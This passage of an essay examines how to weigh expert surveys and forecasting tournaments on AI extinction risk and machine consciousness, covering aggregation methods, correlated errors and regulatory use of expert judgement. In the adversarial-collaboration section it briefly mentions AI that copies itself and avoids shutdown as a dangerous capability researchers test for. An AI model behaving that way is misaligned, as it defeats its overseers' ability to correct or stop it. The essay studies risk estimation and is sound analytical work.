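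The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But experts could give the same estimate of the share of the panel that would call progress rapid while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress was. One might be certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of a leap so dramatic that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could answer 23%, though only the second thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. A third might think such a leap 51% likely, and otherwise expect nobody to call progress rapid. She should answer 100% if she is giving the most likely share, and 51% if she is giving the probability-weighted average.

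Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The panel's own vote can at least settle the question in 2030. Someone could make machine consciousness scorable in the same way by asking what share of consciousness scientists will call some AI system conscious in 2035. The scores would measure how well people predict scientists' opinions, but the scientists could still be wrong.

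### Four months of argument

The persuasion tournament combined reciprocal scoring with debate. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. For dates after 2030, they scored each participant on how well that person predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters.

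The table gives medians published by the Forecasting Research Institute and by Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the institute. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000. In the AI rows, "experts" means AI experts only.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
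| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' estimate for 2030, but only eight times for 2100. In percentage points, though, the gap is wider for later dates.

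Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the fifth with the highest reciprocal scores, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. If skill at predicting other people's forecasts correlated with skill at predicting the future, this would be a reason to trust the low estimates more.

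Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' views. Also, the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

A simpler explanation may be that people tend to assume others think roughly as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone whose own estimate was low would predict the medians well without any special insight, while someone whose estimate was 30% would tend to guess too high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) did find that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

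### Why the two sides did not converge

Neither side persuaded the other much. Two people who reason well, start from the same assumptions and trust each other's honesty each have reason to revise their views when they learn that they disagree. Karger and colleagues therefore say the result would be puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when feedback was less likely to embarrass them. In support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones.

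That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those people sincerely expected dangerous AI to arrive decades later. The explanation applies equally to sceptics, who won't get embarrassing feedback about 2100 either.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One wrote that by the time superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments, people had been working for months and no longer had to post on the forum. Another had spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. A third missed having live conversations. One reader cited dropout rates of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Many participants may hardly have argued, so the tournament is weak evidence that argument can't change minds.

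The institute's next study addressed some of these problems through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

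| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

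Many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well. Both sides put the chance that very capable AI will arrive this century at about 90%, but they disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

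The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close about 1.2 points, or 5%, of a 22.7-point gap. So even after most of these questions resolve in 2030, the scores may not settle much about 2100.

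The study had 11 people on each side, all recruited because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how AI researchers in general would respond to such a debate. Some adversarial collaborations do bring the two sides closer. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

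### Revising in private

Some people hold out in a debate because they don't want to back down in public, and others give in to a famous colleague. The Delphi method tries to avoid both by keeping experts anonymous. They answer, see how the whole group answered and why, and can then revise their answers.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three such rounds, run with 272 experts between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if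 organisations and governments took no further measures. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

These figures are far above the tournament's 0.35% for a catastrophe from AI by 2030, but the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Readers also can't combine the 18 risks into one probability. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a total.

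For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the team counted a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of 3. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because when the median is the top of the scale, at least about half of the answers must be 5, and only a few more are needed to pass 60%.

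The team applied no consensus rule to the probabilities of harm, and the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The experts were not rewarded for accuracy, and the questionnaire filled in their previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Experts who revised their answers may have read a good argument, or may only have noticed that they were far from the group. Saeri and colleagues write that the method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. They suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step, although the adversarial collaboration on AI risk left most of the gap between its participants in place.

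## How strong is the evidence when many experts agree?

Even if experts still disagree widely after months of argument, the survey organiser has to report a result, and most readers will remember one number. The way she combines the answers can make that number several times larger or smaller. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The table shows three common summaries of these answers, and how each changes if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

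| Summary | Original answers | If the 0.1% were 0.0001% | If the 50% were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the five has the right probability but doesn't know which. High answers dominate the mean, and the 50% answer alone accounts for 10 of its 13.2 percentage points. The median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle one, so it suits a reader who trusts which side of the middle the experts are on, but not how far from it they go.

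To get the geometric mean of the odds, the organiser turns each answer into odds, multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root. This treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%. It makes sense if experts are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, and if they mean their extreme answers literally. A single answer of 0% makes the result zero. The method gives very low answers the most influence, even in a survey where some people who type 0 or 1 may just mean "very small".

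In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer to the broadest extinction question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a writer can make the risk look about three times as large by reporting the mean instead of the median. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported that experts gave "an average estimate of 5%" for the chance of AI causing extinction. That figure is the median, and it covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction.

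Reading the 5% as the share of researchers who expected extinction would be a worse mistake. Schwitzgebel made a similar mistake with the 25% median for conscious AI. The mistake is easy to make because some published figures of a similar size are shares of researchers, such as Karanam's 3% who were most worried about a threat to human existence.

### Averaging dates

Forecasts of dates take more processing. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. Each curve has two adjustable settings, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not all three. For example, one respondent estimated a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

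Adamczewski found that the fitted curves matched more than 15% of the answers very poorly. But the pooled forecast hardly changed when he used curves that passed through all three points. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean changed it much more.

| Forecast and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
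| All jobs, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and jobs pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated 50% date for jobs, 2110, is slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 results from a persistently skeptical minority. If a quarter of respondents think machines will never do every job, the mean probability can't rise above 75%, however certain everyone else becomes. The median passes 75% once slightly more than half of respondents do. The median therefore tends to start rising later than the mean and reach high probabilities earlier, which makes the field look more confident.

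Both summaries can also hide a split. When Adamczewski plotted respondents' estimates of the chance that machines will do every job by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Averaging these two confident groups gives about 50%, which looks like shared uncertainty.

He couldn't average the dates themselves, because a few people gave enormous numbers. When asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every job, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. He settled on the median partly for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. He is much more confident that reports should show the spread of answers. His pooled forecast puts the chance of full automation by 2048 at 20%, but a quarter of respondents' forecasts were below 1% and a quarter were above 60%.

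### Two thousand experts, or about five

Averaging helps because people's separate mistakes tend to cancel out. Mistakes that they all make don't. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this matters. If n experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, then

equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

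The formula follows from splitting each expert's error into a part that all the experts share and a part that is independent of the others. If one expert's error has a variance of 1, the shared part contributes ρ and the independent part contributes 1 − ρ. Averaging n experts' answers divides only the independent part's variance by n, which leaves a total variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. Averaging the answers of m fully independent experts would leave a variance of 1/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

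| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | 2,778 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey are worth about five independent experts, and the first ten of them already provide most of that. Ten experts from each of two fields whose errors are unrelated would be worth 7.1, more than all 2,778 from one field. (Meng's formula also has a correlation called ρ, but that one concerns who replies. Shared errors would remain even if everybody replied.)

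Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors are correlated in forecasts of extinction, because measuring errors requires knowing the truth. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations between experts' judgements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they measure the correlation between experts' judgements, not their errors, and judgements are also correlated when everyone is right.

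Cooke (2025) provides a better guide in *Wisdom or Madness*, which analyses 40 panels with 698 experts who gave ranges for 586 quantities whose true values are known. He recorded where the true value fell within each expert's range and found a mean correlation between experts of 0.39, so when one expert's estimate was too low, the others' often were too. These panels estimated measurable quantities, so AI researchers' errors about extinction could be more or less correlated.

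AI researchers' answers on extinction run from 0% to nearly 100%, but that spread doesn't show that the researchers are fairly independent. The spread of answers to one question reflects only the part of the error that differs between people. If every respondent's answer were three times too high, the answers would look just as varied. In Broomell and Budescu's model, careless guessing also lowers the correlation between experts, so a low correlation isn't necessarily a good sign.

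### What the experts share

Broomell and Budescu list the usual reasons why experts' judgements are alike: the experts have access to the same data, had similar training, and read and discuss one another's opinions. All three apply to AI researchers. The organisers of the 2023 survey found respondents through six publication venues, so most of them read many of the same papers and learned the same methods. They had also all watched ChatGPT become famous in the year before they answered.

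Much of what an expert believes is also second-hand. Sandman (2017) points out that experts who haven't read the key studies often repeat what other experts say about them. Few survey respondents claim to have thought extensively about extinction, so many may be passing on an impression of what worried colleagues think.

Numbers can spread in the same way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes odds of 10% or 20% reaching millions of people in September 2026. A researcher who answers a survey after that may answer 10% because she has seen that number so often. This can't explain the 5% median in 2023, however, because the median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when the debate was much smaller. In later surveys, it will be harder to tell opinions that people formed themselves from numbers they picked up in the news.

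Experts on consciousness get nearly all their evidence from humans and other animals. If consciousness works differently in machines, all their theories could be wrong about machines in the same direction.

### Would they say the same if it were false?

Shared errors matter because they make experts likely to agree whether or not they are right. Bayes' rule, which the Digital Consciousness Model also uses, multiplies a reader's odds by the strength of the evidence. When the evidence is agreement among experts,

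strength of the evidence = chance of agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and then learns that most experts accept it. She thinks there is a 60% chance that most experts would accept the claim if it were true. If there is a 50% chance that they would accept it even if it were false, her estimate should rise only to 12%. If that chance is just 10%, her estimate should rise to 40%. The difference comes entirely from how likely the experts would be to accept the claim if it were false.

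One example is the claim that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment unless people do far more to prevent it. Most AI researchers agree that such outcomes have at least a 5% chance, but there are reasons to think most would say so even if AI were safe. A cautious person might answer 5% for any danger that she has heard serious people discuss and can't rule out. The AI Impacts FAQ also reports a 5% median among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, which suggests that people can arrive at 5% without examining the evidence, so that their answers can't depend much on it.

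The median stayed at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while AI improved greatly. Leaving it unchanged could be sensible if nothing in those years showed whether powerful AI can be controlled. Experts did change their forecasts of dates after ChatGPT came out, so their agreement that AI is advancing quickly probably deserves more weight than their agreement about what it will lead to.

The same question applies to a reassuring consensus. If nearly every AI researcher had answered 0%, a reader would have to ask whether those researchers would have noticed a real danger, and whether anyone who had noticed one had already left the field.

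The AI researchers in Dreksler's survey gave a median of 1% for the chance that a conscious AI system existed in 2024. If one had existed, its builders would have seen the same code and test results and had the same reason to distrust anything it said about itself, so most of them would probably still have answered 1%. Suppose experts were 90% likely to deny consciousness in a system without it and 80% likely to deny it in a conscious one. Their denial should then lower a reader's estimate that the system is conscious from 10% to only 9%.

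These percentages are invented, and a consciousness scientist could object that she would do better because she would check the system against a theory. She would be right if the best theory tends to win supporters. But experiments on people haven't yet settled which theory is best, so a true theory is only slightly more likely than a false one to win a majority of experts.

### Followers and checkers

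In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from the followers' agreement, even if there are thousands of them and each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Goldman shows that the same is true of people who copy only some of the time. Suppose Anna's opinion raises a reader's estimate from 10% to 40%, and Ben agrees with Anna 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong. His agreement leaves the estimate at 40%. If he instead agrees 80% of the time when she is right but only 40% when she is wrong, his agreement doubles the odds and raises the estimate to 57%.

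When two experts, Anna and Ben, agree, Ben's opinion can add evidence to Anna's if he formed it separately, perhaps from his own experiment. It can also add evidence if he started from Anna's reasons, looked for flaws she missed and found none. So experts who influence one another still provide separate evidence to the extent that they check what they hear.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence of copying, an outsider may treat experts as independent. Goldman replied that two people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. Coady's *When experts disagree* makes a different objection to Goldman, that the principle behind the guru example isn't true in general. It fails, for instance, when the followers are good at choosing whom to follow, because the guru's popularity is then evidence of his reliability. People can use results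 to choose a doctor or a weather forecaster, but not an authority on extinction.

Goldman lists five things an outsider can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. Readers of these surveys have no track records to use, and they see very little of the experts' arguments because surveys report numbers and leave out most of the reasoning.

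### When a consensus indicates knowledge

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks Goldman's test is too strict for groups that work together. Scientists who divide up a problem and rely on one another's results are far from independent, yet they often learn more than any of them could alone. Miller proposes asking whether knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. It probably is if the experts share standards of evidence, several different kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse.

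His main warning is that independence alone doesn't protect experts from agreeing on a wrong answer, because unrelated biases can point the same way. His example is stomach ulcers, which doctors agreed for about 30 years from the mid-1950s were caused by excess acid. An influential paper had seemed to refute the theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists believed that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies were earning money from antacids that patients had to keep taking. These separate influences on different people all favoured the same wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering their role in ulcers.

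The surveys on extinction do badly on shared standards. The philosopher Steve Fuller, whose view Miller discusses, calls agreement in a poll "accidental" because pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question in the same way and can change the amount of agreement by rewording it. Miller agrees that accidental agreement can't indicate knowledge. In Scientific American, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complained that the scenarios don't say what the AI can do, when it will exist or how it would cause extinction. Two respondents who give the same answer may therefore be thinking of different events.

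Surveys of AI researchers do better on diversity, since respondents come from many countries and from both universities and companies. But only about a tenth of the researchers on the 2023 list were women, and people from outside AI are mostly missing. Researchers can point to experiments in which models misbehave, trends in what AI can do, and arguments about how goals go wrong. Experts disagree about whether this evidence shows a serious danger, so it doesn't meet Miller's requirement that the evidence appear to support a single conclusion.

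In a survey of consciousness researchers, the lack of shared standards is even clearer, because the researchers disagree about what would count as evidence that a machine is conscious.

Hawks's *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* discusses an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, who complains that the public takes scientific consensus to be something like the result of an opinion poll. When climate scientists say there is a consensus, they mean that many lines of research have reached the same conclusion. A poll could record that such a consensus exists, but where the research hasn't been done, it can only record opinions.

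### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for trusting a majority. If people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,001.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right less than 0.1% of the time. To use the theorem, a reader must know whether the voters' chance of being right is above or below 50%, and people usually learn that from a track record. The theorem also requires independent voters, which AI researchers are not, and a right answer, which purely conceptual or moral questions may not have.

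Majorities can even contradict themselves. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* gives a general pattern that fits the debate on machine consciousness well:

| | Some AI system has a global workspace | If so, that system is conscious | That system is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second expert | Yes | No | No |
| Third expert | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

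Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both steps of the argument and rejects its conclusion. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that medians and averages can produce similar conflicts. An organiser could report that the experts support machine consciousness after polling them on the steps, or report the opposite after polling them on the conclusion.

### The case for counting them anyway

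Even with all these warnings, there is a good argument for trusting broad agreement. AI researchers know more than most people about how AI systems work and fail, so their opinions are presumably at least a little better than guesses, and thousands of such opinions should be more informative together. Many researchers also earn their living from AI and would like it to be safe, so a worried answer goes against their interests. Both industry and academia share the worry, with a median of at least 5% in each.

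The combined weight of many slightly useful opinions depends almost entirely on how independent they are. Suppose each researcher's worry is 1% more likely if the danger is real, so that it multiplies the odds by 1.01. If 2,778 independent researchers were worried, they would multiply the odds by about a trillion, and a reader who started at 1% should become practically certain of disaster. If they were equivalent to only five independent researchers, they would multiply the odds by 1.05, and her estimate would barely change. Clemen and Winkler derived their formula for numerical estimates, so the five is only a rough guide here. Almost nobody thinks a survey could justify certainty about extinction, so even people who cite the number of respondents must be assuming a great deal of overlap between them.

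A better argument is that people have less reason to invent testimony against their own interest, so they are more likely to give it if it is true. But a researcher loses nothing by anonymously answering 5%, and that figure is low enough for her to go on working in AI with a clear conscience. Some of her colleagues also have reasons to exaggerate the danger. Worried answers would be stronger evidence if people with a lot to lose gave them under their own names and acted on them, as a few have by resigning.

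Agreement across groups with different knowledge is harder to interpret. The groups may have reached the truth by different routes, or their answers may reflect something they share other than knowledge. The second possibility may explain why AI researchers, the US public and specialists in digital minds gave such similar median estimates of the chance of conscious AI by 2100.

In Cooke's 40 panels, agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. In panels with greater agreement about whether a quantity was high or low, individual experts tended to be worse calibrated but the panel's average guess tended to be closer to the truth, though neither relationship was strong. In panels that were accurate overall, the better experts were those whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as everyone else's, while in inaccurate panels the better experts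 were those who differed from the group. Applying this pattern to a panel requires the true values, because they show whether the panel is accurate.

One benefit of pooling doesn't depend on a track record. The Brier penalty for an average forecast is never higher than the average of the individual penalties, whatever happens. For the five experts who answered between 0.1% and 50%, the mean forecast of 13.2% would get a penalty of 0.017 if there is no catastrophe, against an average of 0.053 for the individual forecasts. If there is a catastrophe, the penalties would be 0.753 and 0.788. The mean is therefore a better choice than one expert picked at random, but this doesn't make it accurate. A similar rule holds for the errors Cooke measured, and in his panels averaging the experts' best guesses was barely better than picking one of them at random.

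The survey also gives readers a reason to look into the danger, even if it is weak evidence about how large the danger is. As Grace says, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That would be reassuring if it were true, but the survey shows that it is false. A reader who had relied on the claim should raise her estimate of the danger.

Organisers could learn more about how many independent opinions a survey contains by asking respondents where their numbers came from. If 500 people name the same essay, a reader shouldn't count them as 500 independent judgements. The organisers could then ask those people for the best objection to the essay and why they reject it. Those who answer well have checked the argument for themselves, so their agreement adds some evidence beyond the author's own opinion.

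## What should such surveys count for in policy and in disputes over the burden of proof?

A government deciding whether to regulate AI has to choose how much weight to give estimates that nobody can check. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) recommend giving such estimates no weight.

They argue that a government must explain to its citizens why it restricts them, whereas someone who bets on a horse needs no reason. In their view, a government should not limit anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who cites a 5% chance of extinction must therefore be able to say where the 5% comes from.

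They see only three ways to answer. A forecaster can point to similar past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction from AI. She can rely on a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and physics gives the size that would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how companies and governments will handle AI. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because of her track record, but she has no track record on extinction.

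They argue that a record on other questions would not help much, because it can't reveal that someone exaggerates tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event with one who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts, far more than anyone could make in a lifetime, to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score.

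Some argue that certain scoring rules push people towards high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule used by the forecasting site Metaculus, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. The argument is a good one for rare disasters that people survive, but nobody would be left to impose the penalty after human extinction.

Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She writes that every policy is implicitly a bet on a guess about the future. A government that leaves AI unregulated is betting that the danger is small or that regulation would do more harm. She thinks that when no trustworthy model exists, the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. She also runs surveys because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

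The two sides are closer than this suggests. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and would rather see them prompt urgent, more dedicated analysis than see governments act on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of possible risks and would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. The two sides mainly disagree about restricting AI development, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject. A commenter on their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be good on balance if the risk is high. That's a fair question, because a policy that does no harm when the risk is negligible can still be much too weak when the risk is high.

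In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words such as "negligible". Numbers also show how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. However, that question had a deadline and a stream of news about troop movements, so the example doesn't show that forecasts of extinction would follow the facts as closely.

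Another of her examples supports her case, perhaps unintentionally. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand means the estimate should already be at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. If the sceptic had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would make her "more concerned", nobody could have found the mistake.

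### What regulators do with expert judgement

Government agencies have used expert elicitation for decades. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has questioned experts about climate change, forests and the cost of small nuclear reactors. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he finds the method valuable when a decision has to be made before the research can be done, but he doesn't regard it as a cheap substitute for research.

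His main condition is that somebody must have predictive expertise on the topic. People can know a lot about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it. He becomes more doubtful the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. By that test, extinction from AI is a poor topic for elicitation.

Morgan agrees with Hickman about words such as "likely", though. When members of an advisory committee to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put numbers on that word, the lowest probability each thought it could cover varied by a factor of about 10,000. An agency that replaced percentages with phrases would hide disagreement without reducing it.

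Morgan also shows why elicitation takes time. In his example, he asks a colleague for the longest it could take to drive to the airport, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65. Respondents to an online survey don't get this kind of follow-up question.

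The EPA followed a procedure like this for fine particles, the tiny specks of soot and other matter in polluted air. Prevented deaths made up 85–95% of the estimated dollar benefits of cleaner air in several of the agency's analyses, so an error in that one quantity could distort the total. *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) describes how the agency questioned 12 health researchers nominated by their peers. The researchers attended a workshop, received a book of the main evidence, and gave interviews of about eight hours each. At a second workshop they saw one another's answers without names. The organisers did not press them to agree, and only one of the 12 changed any of his numbers afterwards.

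Ten of the 12 experts put the chance that fine particles cause early deaths at 90% or more. The other two said 70% and 35%. The experts also estimated how much adult mortality would fall if the average concentration fell by one microgram per cubic metre, and their median estimates ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%. In a country where 2.4 million adults die each year, that would mean about 17,000 to 38,000 fewer deaths a year. Nearly every expert gave a wider range of uncertainty than the most influential studies had reported, which the organisers counted as a success.

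This differs from a survey of AI researchers in more than interview length. The 12 experts could draw on large studies that followed people for years and recorded who died. The EPA published each expert's answers separately, identified by a letter, so readers could see that one of them doubted the whole effect. Morgan, one of the project's six outside reviewers (Mansfield and Patil, 2006, *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*), generally prefers this to combining the answers. He warns that if experts have different theories of how something works, the combined result may represent nobody's opinion. He chooses experts to cover all the main views in a field and doesn't try to find out how many people hold each one.

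### Too uncertain to count

The elicitation followed good procedure, but the government still had to decide how to use the results. The auditing office of the US Congress reported that the EPA considered the estimates in its draft analysis of new particle limits too uncertain to include in the executive summary (GAO 2006). According to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a 2026 report from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, the agency then used the elicitation in dozens of its analyses.

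In January 2026 the agency announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it was "confident enough in the modeling". It argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. The agency told Good Morning America that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits.

Lisa Robinson, who studies health decisions at Harvard, replies in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that leaving out an uncertain benefit encourages people to treat it as zero. She cites the particle standard that the agency adopted in 2024, which it expected to cost about $590 million and bring benefits of over $22 billion in 2032. The benefit estimate could be 37 times too high and the benefits would still cover the costs. Cutting the estimate to 35% of its value, to match the most doubtful of the 12 experts,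 would leave benefits 13 times the costs.

The costs are uncertain too, but the agency kept publishing them. In its January analysis of a rule for gas turbines, EPA (2026) estimated that the rule would save companies between $33.8 million and $87.0 million over eight years. That range reflects an assumption that companies will build two to four large, efficient turbines of a certain type in each five-year period. The assumption may be sensible, but it is a guess, and the agency based a dollar estimate on it while declining to put a dollar value on early deaths.

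The case is relevant to AI because officials called the evidence on fine particles too uncertain, even though it is far better than any available on extinction. An agency can always say it isn't "confident enough", because the phrase has no fixed level. Narayanan and Kapoor have a much stronger reason to distrust the numbers on AI, since those estimates differ by far more than a factor of two and have no mortality data behind them. But Robinson's objection applies to AI too, since ignoring an unreliable estimate of 5% doesn't show that the risk is 0%.

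### When the exact number matters

Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is p, the measure is worth paying for as long as

cost < p ÷ 10 × loss

Putting this in dollars requires valuing the loss. American agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them. In an example from Resources for the Future, people would each pay $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, which implies a value of $1 million per death prevented. Agencies now use around $10 million. At that value, extinction would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, counting only the 340 million people alive in the United States.

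| Estimate of the risk | Whose median | Most that removing a tenth of the risk is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | AI safety and existential-risk leaders, 2026 | $85 trillion |
| 5% | Authors at AI conferences and journals, 2023 | $17 trillion |
| 3% | AI experts in the persuasion tournament, 2022 | $10 trillion |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the same tournament | $1.3 trillion |
| 1 in 30 million | College graduates who answered in "1 in X" form | $11 million |

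The groups answered different questions, so the rows show how much the limit depends on the choice of estimate, not how much the groups disagree. The limit varies 66-fold between 0.38% and 25%.

A testing programme that costs $100 million passes at all four of the higher estimates, so an official considering it doesn't need to know which one is right. A restriction on AI that costs $5 trillion in lost growth passes at 3% but fails at 0.38%. A restriction that costs $30 trillion, about a year of American output, passes only at 25%.

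It is often easier to start from the cost and work out how large the risk would have to be:

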